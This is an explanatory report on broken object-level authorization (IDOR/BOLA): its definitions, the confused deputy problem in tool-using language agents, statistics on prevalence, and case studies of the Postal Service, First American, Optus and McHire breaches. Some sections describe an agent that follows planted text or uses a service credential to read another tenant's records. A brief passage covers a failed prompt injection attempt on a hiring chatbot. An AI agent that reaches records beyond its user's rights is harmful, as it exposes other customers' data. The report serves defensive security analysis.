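# Object-Level Authorization Failures in Tool-Using Language Agents

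## What is an object-level authorization failure, and how can an agent cause one?

Object-level authorization is the check that a caller is allowed to perform a given action on a particular record. Many online services keep all their customers' records in one system and give each record an identifier, such as an account or invoice number. A program requests a record by sending its identifier, and the service returns the record. If the service doesn't check that the caller has a right to that record, it has an object-level authorization failure, and one customer can read or change another customer's data.

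Web developers have had a name for object-level authorization failures since at least 2007, but language agents can cause them in a new way. A language agent is a program in which a large language model decides what requests to send to other software and writes the identifiers in those requests. If the model writes a wrong identifier, the outcome depends on whether someone else has built a check that the request is authorized for the object it identifies.

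### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, keep their books with the same online accounting service. Each firm is a tenant, meaning a customer whose data must be kept separate from other customers' data on the same system. Ash owns invoice 1041, and Birch owns invoice 1042.

When Ash's bookkeeper opens an invoice, the service first has to authenticate the caller, or establish who they are, usually with a password or a signed token. The principal is the person or program on whose authority a request arrives. Authorization is the separate check on what the principal may do. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes guidance and risk rankings for developers, defines it in its *Authorization Cheat Sheet* as verifying that "a requested action or service is approved for a specific entity", wording it takes from the US standards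 agency NIST. A correct password proves that the bookkeeper works for Ash, but the bookkeeper may still not be allowed to see everything the service can display.

Authorization also has two levels, which developers easily confuse. Function-level authorization determines whether a person may read invoices at all, while object-level authorization determines whether that person may read a particular record, such as invoice 1042. *CRV2 CheckAuthzEachRequest*, an older OWASP page for code reviewers, recommends checking both. For data, it recommends that the application test whether the record belongs to the authenticated user or whether that user should have access for some other reason. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, attributes object-level failures to checks that cover the function but not the object.

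Code that looks careful can still have this gap. Auth0's *How Fine Grained Authorization Solves Broken Object Access Level Authorization* (2025) describes a bank whose software checks that a customer's access token is valid and that it grants permission to read accounts. A customer who requests a friend's account passes both checks, so the bank returns the friend's data. The fix is an ownership check, a few lines of code that fetch the account, compare its owner with the user named in the token, and refuse the request if they differ.

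Auth0 sells authorization software and has a reason to stress how hard the problem gets, but the complications it describes are real. An account can have several holders with different rights. A branch employee should see the accounts of that branch, and a regional manager those of several branches. Checking only whether the caller is the owner would lock all these people out, so in practice an ownership check has to compare the caller with everyone who has a right to the record. This difficulty arises when a request names a record. A request for "my profile" avoids it because the service can identify the user from the login.

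If Ash's bookkeeper requests Birch's invoice 1042 and the service has only the login and function checks, the service returns the invoice. With an ownership check as well, it rejects the request.

### Why the name moved from the identifier to the check

The older name for the flaw is insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. OWASP's *Top 10 2007-Insecure Direct Object Reference* (2007) described a developer who exposes a reference to an internal object, such as a file or a database record, in a web address or a form, where an attacker can alter it. The entry said that an access check would prevent the harm, but the name emphasized the reference, as did half of the usual advice. Montana State University's *Insecure Direct Object References* advised developers either to check access on every use or to give each user or session indirect references in place of the real ones. In the indirect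 design, Ash's browser might receive a list numbered from 1 to 20, while the server stores which invoice each number stands for. Birch's invoice would not be on the list, so Ash's browser could not refer to it.

That second remedy became harder to apply as software changed. Servers used to keep track of what the user was looking at, but phone apps and modern web pages now do this themselves, according to Traceable's *A Deep Dive On The Most Critical API Vulnerability*, written by a participant in OWASP's work on APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). The server no longer has a record of which past trip a passenger is viewing, so the app has to send the trip's identifier. OWASP's 2019 report on API risks gave much the same reason: the server "usually does not fully track the client's state" and relies on identifiers from the client (quoted in ADTmag's *API Security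 Project Identifies Top 10 Vulnerabilities*, 2019).

OWASP ranked the flaw first among API risks in that report and called it broken object level authorization, or BOLA. According to Auth0, the old name wrongly suggested that the problem was the identifier rather than the authorization check. A developer who blames the identifier will try to make it hard to guess, for instance by replacing 1042 with a long random string. Both Auth0 and OWASP consider this insufficient on its own, because anyone who obtains the string some other way gets the record. Relying on it would be especially odd with agents, since they routinely read identifiers in emails, documents and earlier results.

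MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure. *CWE-639* covers systems that fail to stop one user from reaching another's record by "modifying the key value identifying the data". In its example, which is similar to the Ash and Birch example, a program shows each user a list of their own invoices, and the developer relies on that list to restrict access. The program then fetches any invoice number it receives, even one that wasn't on the list. *CWE-862* covers software that performs no authorization check when someone tries to reach a resource. In one of its examples, a message board requires a valid login but then shows a logged-in user any private message, including those addressed to other people.

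These two examples describe nearly the same bug, but they sit on different branches of MITRE's catalogue, which places CWE-639 under incorrect authorization and keeps CWE-862 for missing authorization. An analyst who finds the accounting service returning invoice 1042 could defend either label, which makes counts of each entry harder to interpret. MITRE also cautions in the CWE-862 entry that role-based permissions may not protect users from others with the same role. Ash's bookkeeper and Birch's bookkeeper have the same role, so a rule based on that role cannot distinguish between them.

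Specialists have not fully settled how the names relate, though the distinction makes no difference for invoice 1042. Traceable treats IDOR and BOLA as the same thing. MITRE regards OWASP's IDOR as broader than CWE-639 because it also includes path traversal, where an attacker manipulates a file path to escape the permitted folder. MITRE's team suspects that IDOR is a part of BOLA, but its October 2026 entry still lists the question for further research.

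### What changes when an agent sends the request

Most of this guidance focuses on attackers. OWASP's cheat sheet says that honest mistakes can enable unauthorized access, but that fully realizing the threat typically takes malicious intent. That assumption is fair for people using a web page, who rarely type another firm's invoice number by accident, but weaker for software that generates the number anew each time.

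Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe an agent as working in a loop: it takes in the current state of its environment, reasons about what to do, and acts, often through a tool call. With words in place of most of their symbols, the choice of action at step $t$ is

$$\text{action}_t \sim f(\,\cdot \mid \text{instruction}, \text{history}, \text{memory})$$

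The language model is $f$. The instruction comes from the user, the history holds the agent's earlier actions and their results, and the memory is what the agent has stored from previous tasks. The symbol $\sim$ means the model samples the action from a probability distribution. So the "1042" in a call such as get_invoice(1042) is generated text, conditioned on all of the model's input. The expression contains no step that looks up who owns invoice 1042, so any ownership check has to happen in other software.

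The model writes the tool's name and the argument values. The surrounding application reads them, attaches a credential and sends the request to the accounting service. The credential may be the user's own login or a service credential, which is a key that belongs to the application and usually gives access to many tenants' records.

Suppose Ash's bookkeeper asks an assistant what is due on Ash's latest invoice. The assistant should call get_invoice(1041) but calls get_invoice(1042) instead. The model may have misread a document, guessed, or followed text that someone planted, but the service receives the same request in each case. If the call succeeds, it is a boundary crossing, which is a tool call that reads or changes a record the agent's user has no right to access.

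When the agent uses Ash's own login, the failure works much as it did before agents. The accounting service treats Ash as the principal and returns Birch's invoice, number 1042, unless it checks who owns the invoice. If it does check, it refuses the request and the assistant gets an error message.

The same check can pass when the assistant uses a service credential. The principal is now the company that makes the assistant, which serves both Ash and Birch. Its credential must open both firms' invoices for the product to work, so the accounting service treats the company as a permitted user of both 1041 and 1042. The service runs its ownership check correctly, finds that the caller is permitted, and returns Birch's invoice to an assistant working for Ash. To catch the error, some software has to compare the invoice's owner with Ash.

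| Credential on the request | No ownership check | Check against the credential's holder | Check against the user, Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's own login | Returns invoice 1042 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Service credential | Returns invoice 1042 | Returns invoice 1042 | Refuses |

The last column works only if Ash's identity comes from the bookkeeper's authenticated session. If the model also writes the tenant's name as an argument, it can supply both the wrong invoice and the name of that invoice's owner in a single mistake.

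Inspecting the call alone would not reveal the failure, because Birch's assistant can legitimately send exactly the same call, get_invoice(1042). Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a file with a particular identifier, which is routine in one context and a breach in another. They treat security as a relation between an action and its context, including who the user is and what that user is allowed to access.

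### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a precedent for the service-credential case from the era of shared mainframes. Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and it had permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for the directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

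Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had the user's authority to write the user's output and its own authority to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one applied when it opened a file, so it confused them. The assistant also has two sources of authority. Ash's request justifies reading Ash's invoices, while the service credential gives access to everyone's, and the bare number 1042 does not indicate which authority should apply.

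Hardy's account of how the bug arose also applies to agents' tools. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct at first and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler the extra licence. Similarly, a developer might build an invoice tool to run under one customer's login, where the accounting service's ownership check protects everyone. If a colleague later switches the tool to a service credential so that it can serve all customers, the same flaw can appear without any change to the tool's own logic. MITRE notes that missing authorization can arise in a similar way, when developers move a single-user application to a multi-user setting.

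Hardy found the obvious patches inadequate. If the compiler had refused to write to the billing file, other sensitive files in the directory would still have been exposed. If it had refused to write to the whole directory, it would have blocked users with legitimate reasons to write there. The engineers added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. With capabilities, a program could not name a file without also presenting the authority to open it.

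Siu and colleagues turn the idea into a condition that one can test. They represent permissions as a set $\mathbf{R}$ of pairs, where a pair $(s_1, s_2)$ in the set means that $s_1$ may access $s_2$. User A's pair with A's own calendar is in the set, and A's pair with B's calendar is not. The agent has pairs of its own. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a target for which

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in \mathbf{R}$$

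An agent can cause an object-level authorization failure by using its own access to reach a target that the user has no right to access. For example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, and it runs the query.

Ash's assistant meets the condition when it uses the service credential. The pair (Ash, invoice 1042) is not in $\mathbf{R}$, the pair (assistant, invoice 1042) is, and get_invoice(1042) reads the invoice. Siu and colleagues call this an attack, and the employee in their example does ask outright for forbidden data, but neither expression includes a term for intent. The condition therefore holds even though Ash's bookkeeper wanted Ash's own invoice.

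Their classification of the case is less convincing than the condition itself. They classify the confused deputy as a violation of "source authorization", which they define elsewhere as whether an instruction came from an authenticated source. Ash's bookkeeper is an authenticated source, so the instruction passes that test. The problem shows up in the missing pair between Ash and invoice 1042, which a defence that only traces where instructions come from would not check.

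When the assistant uses Ash's own login, it has no rights beyond Ash's, so it does not meet the condition. If the accounting service still returns invoice 1042, the service is the deputy, because it can read every invoice in its database and has used that access for a caller with no right to that invoice.

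## How common are these flaws, and what can bug bounty data tell us?

Nobody has measured what share of online services fail to check whether a caller is allowed to access the record it requests. Public figures cover things such as applications that failed a test, published vulnerabilities, and reports that companies paid for. Authorization failures rank high in nearly all of these figures, and the bounty figures have been rising. But none of them gives the probability that a particular accounting service would send one customer's invoice to another.

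### The OWASP rankings

BOLA ranked first in both editions of OWASP's list of the top ten API risks, published in December 2019 and June 2023. The 2023 edition still appears to be current, since *OWASP API Security Top 10*, a guide from the software company WSO2, uses it alongside OWASP's newer 2025 list for web applications. The ranking shows what specialists worry about most, but it doesn't measure how common the flaw is. It also isn't independent of the bounty figures, because the 2019 edition drew on data from bug bounty platforms as well as on researchers and industry surveys, according to an online tutorial also called *OWASP API Security Top 10*.

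OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) reports that, on average, 3.73% of the applications tested had a flaw in its top category, broken access control. Testing companies and other donors contributed the data, which covers more than 2.8 million applications. The category combines 40 CWE entries, including some for quite different problems, such as tricking a server into sending requests on an attacker's behalf. OWASP's summary doesn't give a separate figure for object-level failures. It also counts each application only once, however many instances of a weakness it has.

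OWASP warns that its results are "largely limited to what the industry can test for in an automated fashion", and automated tests are poor at finding object-level failures. The results therefore don't show that about 96% of applications are free of the problem.

### Why scanners miss the flaw

A vulnerability scanner sends unusual input to an application and looks for signs that something broke. For many flaws, these signs are similar across applications. In cross-site scripting (XSS), for example, an application repeats an attacker's code inside a web page, so a scanner can send harmless code and check whether it appears in the page.

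When Ash requests invoice 1042, the service returns a well-formed invoice and reports success, exactly as it does for invoice 1041. The response would be correct if Birch had shared that invoice with Ash. Whether it is a failure depends on the accounting service's rules about who may see what, and a general-purpose scanner doesn't have those rules.

A tester can do better by creating a record in one account and requesting it from another, but still has to know whether the second account should have access. Kaur (2026), in *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild*, argues that a tool has to work out which values in a request refer to objects, whether the responses differ between users, and whether that difference violates a boundary. Kaur estimates that trying only neighbouring ID numbers would find roughly a fifth to a quarter of the flaws in a sample of public bounty reports.

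Tools that read source code are more likely to find these flaws. The CWE-639 entry, reproduced on GCVE's public vulnerability database page *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*, rates this kind of analysis as highly effective, though it says only that the tools can find "some instances". They can follow an identifier from the request to the database and flag a lookup that has no authorization check, but they can't easily determine whether an existing check enforces the right rule.

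In July 2023 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency, issued a joint advisory on IDOR, *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*. They warned that the flaws are common and hard to prevent outside the development process, because each case is different and no standard library function fixes them all. They also warned that attackers can exploit the flaws at scale with automated tools. Both can be true because a defender's scanner has to work out whose record it received, while an attacker who has found one unprotected service can collect everything it returns. The agencies cited past breaches but didn't estimate how many services have the flaw.

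### Published vulnerabilities

Another way to count these flaws is to use the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public register that assigns a number to each known flaw in a particular product. Many CVE records carry a CWE label for the underlying mistake. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks these mistakes by frequency and severity, using 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025. Missing authorization (CWE-862) rose from ninth to fourth. CWE-639, the entry that most closely matches the invoice example, rose from 30th to 24th, which is high for a catalogue of more than 900 weaknesses. The 2025 list seems to be the latest, since MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) includes no successor among its announcements from early September to 28 October 2026.

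Some of the movement in the list came from MITRE's decision in 2025 to stop merging narrow labels into broader ones before counting. One broad entry on privilege management had 219 records under the new method and would have had 633 with all its narrower entries merged in, which MITRE (2025) thinks would probably have kept it in the top 25. A weakness can therefore change rank even if developers make the mistake just as often as before. Analysts can also reasonably file the same bug under either CWE-862 or CWE-639, as the invoice example showed.

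MITRE's list also shows how many records for each weakness appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The number is zero for both CWE-862 and CWE-639, compared with 20 for one type of command injection. These zeros seem at first to conflict with the 2023 advisory, which said that attackers frequently exploit IDOR in data breaches, and with CISA's notice of the list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which describes the entries as weaknesses that adversaries exploit.

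This is probably because CVE records mostly cover software that customers install and have to update themselves. When a company finds an ownership check missing from its own website, it can fix the site for everyone at once, and often nobody files a CVE record. Exceptions include a record for TrueFiling, an online service for filing court documents, where logged-in users could change identifiers and see parts of other people's cases. Still, we can learn very little from the zeros about attacks on online services, which hold most tenants' data.

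The number of CVE records under CWE-639 is growing quickly. GCVE's page listed 5,253 in a copy from 22 September 2026 or later and 5,817 by 12 November, an increase of 564 in about seven weeks at most. Some of this growth presumably reflects where researchers are looking. Wordfence, a WordPress security company, filed 2,429 records of all kinds in a recent 180-day period, so its choice of what to examine can noticeably affect the totals. The records also don't show how many products researchers examined and found to be sound.

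### What HackerOne counts

In a bug bounty program, a company pays outside researchers who report flaws in its systems. Because people do much of the testing, bounty data can include flaws that scanners miss. HackerOne and Bugcrowd run platforms for these programs and sell the service they are measuring, so they have an interest in customers believing that serious flaws are common and that paid researchers are good at finding them. Bugcrowd contributed data to OWASP's 2025 list, which combines its findings with those of companies that sell scanners.

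The figures below, broken down by type of flaw, come from HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) and cover July 2024 to June 2025. The last column is the rewards divided by the number of valid reports.

| Type of flaw | Valid reports | Change over the year | Rewards | Reward per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 13,197 | −14% | $8.4 million | $635 |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | +18% | $8.8 million | $1,001 |
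| IDOR | 6,016 | +29% | $7.6 million | $1,265 |
| Improper authorization | 1,168 | −9% | $1.0 million | $823 |

IDOR made up about 7% of HackerOne's 84,900 valid reports, up from roughly 6% the year before, and earned about 9% of the $81 million in bounties. IDOR reports grew by 116% over five years, according to HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, while valid reports of all kinds have grown by 20% since 2021. HackerOne (2026) gives totals of 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payouts for the year to June 2026.

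HackerOne attributes the fall in "improper authorization" to more precise labelling, with researchers and reviewers now filing similar flaws as IDOR or improper access control. The percentages imply that improper authorization lost only about 115 reports, while the other two labels gained about 2,700 combined. Relabelling is a plausible reason for the fall, but it can't explain much of the increase in the other two labels unless new improper authorization reports replaced most of those that were relabelled.

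The labels are also unreliable. Kaur took the 200 most upvoted public HackerOne reports from 2021 to early 2026 that had an IDOR or improper access control label. Only 84 (42%) were confirmed cases of BOLA. About 35 described another kind of flaw, and others involved a login bypass but no particular record, or gave too little detail to judge. The 42% can't be applied to HackerOne's 6,016 IDOR reports, because more than two-thirds of Kaur's sample had the broader access control label. But counting all reports with either label as BOLA would clearly overstate the number of BOLA cases.

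HackerOne's bounty figures by industry cover all types of flaw. Computer software companies paid $9.7 million, internet and online services $8.4 million, retailers $5.7 million, financial services and insurance $4.1 million, and governments $1.3 million. HackerOne singles out IDOR in financial services, saying it led to full account takeover in 40–70% of cases. Yet only one of Kaur's 84 confirmed reports came from a financial technology program. Kaur attributes this to the sector's reluctance to publish, which would make public disclosures a poor guide to which industries have the flaw. That explanation seems right, given how much the sector pays for reports.

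### How reports can rise while the flaw becomes rarer

It is tempting to read a 29% rise in IDOR reports as a sign that developers are getting worse at authorization. A simple model shows why this doesn't follow. An endpoint is an address where a service accepts a particular kind of request, such as fetching an invoice. If each flawed endpoint leads to at most one valid report a year, then

$$\text{reports} = N \times p \times d$$

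where $N$ is the number of endpoints open to bounty researchers, $p$ is the share of them with the flaw, and $d$ is the chance that someone finds and reports a given flaw that year. In this invented example, developers improve while the platform grows and researchers look harder:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints, $N$ | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Share with the flaw, $p$ | 2.0% | 1.5% |
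| Flawed endpoints, $N \times p$ | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Chance of a report, $d$ | 10% | 15% |
| Valid reports | 200 | 270 |

Reports rise by 35%, although the flaw rate falls by a quarter and the total number of flawed endpoints also falls. HackerOne publishes the number in the bottom row, but nobody publishes $N$ or $d$ for IDOR, so the flaw rate $p$ can't be calculated. The 29% rise would be consistent with no change in $p$ if $N \times d$ also grew by 29%.

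Cross-site scripting is a rough comparison for IDOR, since much the same researchers look for both on the same platform. Cross-site scripting reports fell by 14% in the year that IDOR reports rose by 29%, so general growth in bug hunting can't explain the whole difference. Either IDOR became more common relative to cross-site scripting, or researchers shifted their attention to it. The payouts give some support to the second explanation, because a valid IDOR report earned about twice as much on average as one for cross-site scripting.

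HackerOne has evidence that pay affects the number of reports. In 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20%, valid reports fell by an average of 22% from the 12 weeks before the cut to the 12 weeks after. HackerOne describes no control group, and companies might cut bounties just as researchers are running out of easy finds. HackerOne also benefits when customers keep bounties high. Still, pay probably makes some difference to where researchers spend their time.

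AI tools are also changing $d$. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and about a quarter were valid, according to company co-founder Rice in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*. In June, HackerOne put the yearly growth in submissions at 92%. These figures cover all kinds of flaws and measure how much people and their tools submit, which can change much faster than the quality of the software they test.

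In 2025, fully automated tools were still mostly finding simpler flaws. Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that 78% of the tools' valid findings on HackerOne were cross-site scripting. People therefore probably found most of that year's IDOR cases, often with AI assistance, since 67% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed used AI or automation. HackerOne expected the automated tools to start finding IDOR at scale, which could cause a jump in IDOR reports even if developers are making fewer mistakes.

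### What the reports reveal about the flaw itself

Bounty reports are more useful for learning what these failures look like. In 44 of Kaur's 84 confirmed cases, the main unauthorized action was reading data, and in 39 it was changing, deleting or triggering something. A test that only checks whether Ash can read Birch's invoice would miss the cases where Ash can delete it. Seven cases crossed a boundary between organizations, as the Ash and Birch example does, and most of the others involved individual users' records.

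The cases are also relevant to the old advice to make identifiers hard to guess. Kaur could determine the identifier's format in 51 cases, and 31 of these used consecutive numbers. The other 20 are limited evidence against that advice, because they include usernames, email addresses and encoded values that a person can decode into an ordinary number. Only about two cases involved long random identifiers, which had leaked through the service's other responses. Random identifiers probably stop some guessing, but these cases confirm that they can't replace the ownership check.

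Kaur's sample is small and favours reports that other users found interesting. It covers 29 programs, and HackerOne's own program supplied 13 of the 84 confirmed cases. A language model first classified the reports, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. Kaur also classified 20 of the reports independently, and 17 of those classifications matched. State-changing failures were the largest of Kaur's six groups, at 42% of cases, but fell to second, at 32%, when every program counted equally.

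## What did the large API breaches have in common?

Bounty reports contain little information about how long a flaw stayed open or how much data leaked through it. For a few large cases, those details are available from regulators, court filings and the people who found the flaws. Four well-documented cases involved a US Postal Service system for tracking mail (2018), the title insurer First American (2019), the Australian phone company Optus (2022) and McHire, the hiring platform used by McDonald's restaurants (2025).

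In each breach, callers could get other people's data by changing which records they requested. But failed object-level authorization was only part of the problem in three of them. First American and Optus returned records to callers who hadn't logged in, and McHire had an account with a default password.

### The Postal Service's tracking API

The Postal Service case is the simplest, because callers did have to log in. Its Informed Visibility service lets businesses and other bulk mailers track their mail in near real time. In November 2018 KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that the service's API let anyone with a usps.com account look up details of about 60 million other users, including email and street addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and mailing campaign data.

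Callers could search by email address, for example, instead of guessing an account number. Many of the API's functions also accepted wildcards, which are search terms that match every record.

The API identified the caller, although KrebsOnSecurity called this an authentication weakness. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, told the site that the API should have checked that the caller's account had permission to read the data. Weaver was also willing to bet that the Postal Service had no such control on changes to the data. He was at least partly right, because a user could request changes to someone else's account and could turn an ordinary account into a business account or back again. But at least one kind of change had some protection that reads lacked. When Krebs tried to change the email address on his own account through the API, the system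 first sent a confirmation link to the existing address.

The anonymous researcher who found the flaw said they had told the Postal Service about it more than a year earlier and received no reply. In October 2018, the Postal Service's inspector general published a security assessment of Informed Visibility. The auditors found problems with authentication and encryption but seem to have missed this flaw. The Postal Service fixed the API within about a week of Krebs hearing about the flaw.

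The Postal Service said it was still investigating and had no information that anyone had used the flaw to exploit customer records. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because such lookups would have looked like normal use.

### First American's document links

First American sells title insurance, which protects property buyers and lenders against other people's claims to the property. Staff shared documents through its EaglePro system, which emailed links to people involved in a sale. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Statement of Charges and Notice of Hearing* (2020) describes a flaw in these links. Anyone with a link could open the documents without logging in. The link contained a document number, and First American numbered its documents consecutively, so changing the number opened a different document. Until May 2019 the links never expired.

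In effect, anyone with a link to a document had permission to open it. The numbering therefore mattered much more than it would have behind a login, because nothing else kept strangers out. With one link, a stranger could reach any of the more than 850 million documents in the company's main store, including those no one had ever shared.

Many of the documents were sensitive. In April 2018, the store held 753 million documents, and employees had marked 65 million of them as containing private information such as Social Security numbers or bank details. The company also checked a random sample of 1,000 unmarked documents and found private information in 30% of them. If that rate held for all 688 million unmarked documents, about 206 million more contained private information.

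Part of the problem in this case was missing authentication. EaglePro didn't identify who was requesting a document, so it couldn't check whether that person was allowed to read it. A login would have kept strangers out, but a buyer in one sale could still have opened the papers from another unless the company had also added an ownership check. According to the charges, First American's security staff recommended a login in June 2019, after the flaw had become public, and senior management rejected the idea.

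The company itself had found the flaw in December 2018 during a penetration test (an authorized simulated attack). The testers also found that Google had indexed more than 5,000 of the exposed documents. They looked at ten exposed documents, found nothing private in them, and urged the team responsible for EaglePro to investigate further, but the team didn't. A random sample of ten unmarked documents would have had only about a 3% chance ($0.7^{10}$) of containing nothing private, so these ten were probably unrepresentative.

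First American rated the flaw a medium risk, which required a fix within 45 days. A clerical error changed the rating to low risk, with a 90-day deadline, according to US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) findings reported by KrebsOnSecurity (2021). The company assigned the fix to a new employee who had little experience in data security and never received the test report. It missed the longer deadline too, and shut off outside access only when Krebs reported the flaw on May 24, 2019, more than five months after the test. New York's charges date the flaw to 2014 and the SEC dated the exposure to 2013, so it lasted roughly four and a half to six years.

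Nobody knows how many documents people took in that time, because First American's logs went back only to June 2018. In the 11 months the logs covered, automated programs accessed more than 350,000 documents without authorization. Yet the company said in August 2019 that an outside investigation had identified only 32 consumers whose private information had probably been accessed. Counts of documents and people aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still hard to explain, because if even 1% of the documents had contained private information, that would have been more than 3,500 documents.

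The SEC (2021) fined First American $487,616 for its disclosures. Senior executives had issued public statements about the flaw without knowing that the company's security staff had found it months earlier. First American neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. It settled New York's case in November 2023 for $1 million. According to the summary of the New York order in *Cyber(in)security* (Fava, Falcon and Hasler), First American had many security policies but hadn't fully put them into practice, and its controls on EaglePro weren't sufficient to keep unauthorized users from private information.

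### Optus's dormant endpoint

Early reports on the Optus breach, such as IT Security Guru's *Optus telco data breach* (2022), attributed it to an API that didn't authenticate its callers. Customers were supposed to use the API to see their own account data, but according to CPO Magazine, attackers could cycle through numbers in the web address and retrieve other customers' information.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates phone companies, sued Optus in 2024. It alleged that the API did have access controls, but that Optus changed the code in a way that let callers bypass one of them, according to iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*. Light Reading's *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach* dates the error to September 2018, after the site had gone dormant in 2017.

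In August 2021 Optus noticed the same error on its main website. ACMA alleges that the company fixed it there but not on the dormant site, and that it had at least three chances to realize the dormant site was vulnerable too. An attacker used the flaw from 17 to 20 September 2022, and Optus took the endpoint offline on the 21st.

The attacker obtained personal information about millions of current and former customers, including passport and driver's license numbers, and demanded payment. The attacker published 10,000 records before withdrawing the threat and deleting the posts. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, has brought a second case, alleging that Optus failed to take reasonable steps to protect about 9.5 million people's information (OAIC, *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus*). ACMA, suing under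 a different law, alleges 3.6 million contraventions, a number that Optus disputes, according to iTnews' *Optus reins in speculation of data breach penalty size*.

Optus has confirmed the coding error but says that a determined criminal exploited it, imitating normal customer activity and rotating through tens of thousands of internet addresses to avoid detection. *Cyberattackers knew Optus systems, Australian telecom company tells court* (Sinha, 2024) reports that Optus's formal defence rejected ACMA's claim that the attack wasn't highly sophisticated. The attacker's skill may matter to the court, but it has little bearing on the missing check. Rotating addresses helps an attacker get around limits on how many requests one address can send, but a working ownership check would refuse a stranger's request from any address.

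It is less clear how much of the Optus failure was object-level. ACMA released its filing with parts blacked out, and press summaries don't establish whether the broken control checked the caller's login, the caller's right to a particular record, or both. The breach is good evidence of what happens when an API gives customer records to anyone who supplies the right number, but weaker evidence about services that identify their callers.

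### McHire's chatbot and its ordinary API

People applying for jobs through McHire chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the platform, which they describe in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*. They tried prompt injection, which means giving a language model text that it may treat as an instruction. It didn't work, apparently because Olivia could give only preset replies.

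They got in through a login page for Paradox staff, where "123456" worked as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant. They applied for a job there and noticed that the website fetched their application from an API using an ID number of about 64 million. Requests with lower numbers returned other applicants' names, contact details and application histories. The API also returned a token for logging in to the site as the applicant, so someone who exploited the flaw to read an application could also have acted in that applicant's name.

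The password and the API were separate failures. The password let Carroll and Curry in as outsiders, but they say that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have reached the same records. If Paradox had only changed the password, a restaurant manager with a proper login could still have read applications to other restaurants.

The number of people at risk is disputed. ian.sh puts it at more than 64 million applicants, but that figure matches the number on the test application, so it may come from the numbering rather than a count of people. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says the records were chat interactions, not job applications, and that most contained no personal information about a candidate. The researchers downloaded seven records to confirm the flaw, and five contained personal information, but that sample is too small to show which side is right.

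Paradox took responsibility and said that nobody else had used the test account, which had been idle since 2019. This doesn't rule out misuse through ordinary McHire accounts, and Paradox didn't mention checking for any in its statement. The company's penetration tests had missed the flaw. After Carroll and Curry reported it, the test login stopped working in under two hours, and Paradox confirmed a full fix the next evening. Nobody has said publicly when the API flaw first appeared.

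In the McHire breach, an ordinary web API gave applicants' information to the wrong people. The chatbot, Olivia, only collected the information, so the same thing could have happened if applicants had filled in a form. People sometimes call it an AI breach because the product was a chatbot.

### Which patterns hold up

| | Postal Service | First American | Optus | McHire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Email address or other search term, including wildcards | Consecutive document number | Number in a web address | Consecutive chat number |
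| What failed | No ownership check | No login or ownership check | Code change broke an access control | No ownership check, plus a default password |
| Time open | Over a year | About 4½ to 6 years | 4 years (alleged) | Unknown |
| Who found it first | Outside researcher | Company's own testers | Company, on its main site only | Outside researchers |
| Records within reach | 60 million accounts | Over 800 million documents | Data on about 9.5 million people | 64 million chats (number of applicants disputed) |
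| Known to have been taken | None | Over 350,000 documents in 11 months | Data on millions of people | 7 chats, by the researchers |
| Changes to data | Some possible | None reported | None reported | None reported, but login tokens exposed |

In all four cases, a caller could go through many records with little effort. Three had predictable identifiers that a caller could count through, while the Postal Service's API let callers search by email address or retrieve everything at once. Long random document numbers would have helped a great deal at First American, where the link was the only barrier, but they wouldn't have protected the Postal Service's users.

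Only one of the four breaches clearly involved developers protecting most endpoints and overlooking one, which isn't enough to call this a regularity. Optus repaired its main site and left the dormant one open. The confirmation email at the Postal Service is a partial example. At First American the gap was in the basic design of the document links, and the accounts of McHire don't cover whether similar endpoints had better checks.

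Three of the four breaches came through endpoints in active use, so finding and shutting down unused endpoints would not have prevented them. Only Optus had a forgotten endpoint. Carroll and Curry call McHire's API internal, but the restaurants' own web pages relied on it, and Paradox had forgotten the test account, not the API. The flaws at the Postal Service and First American were in products that customers used every day.

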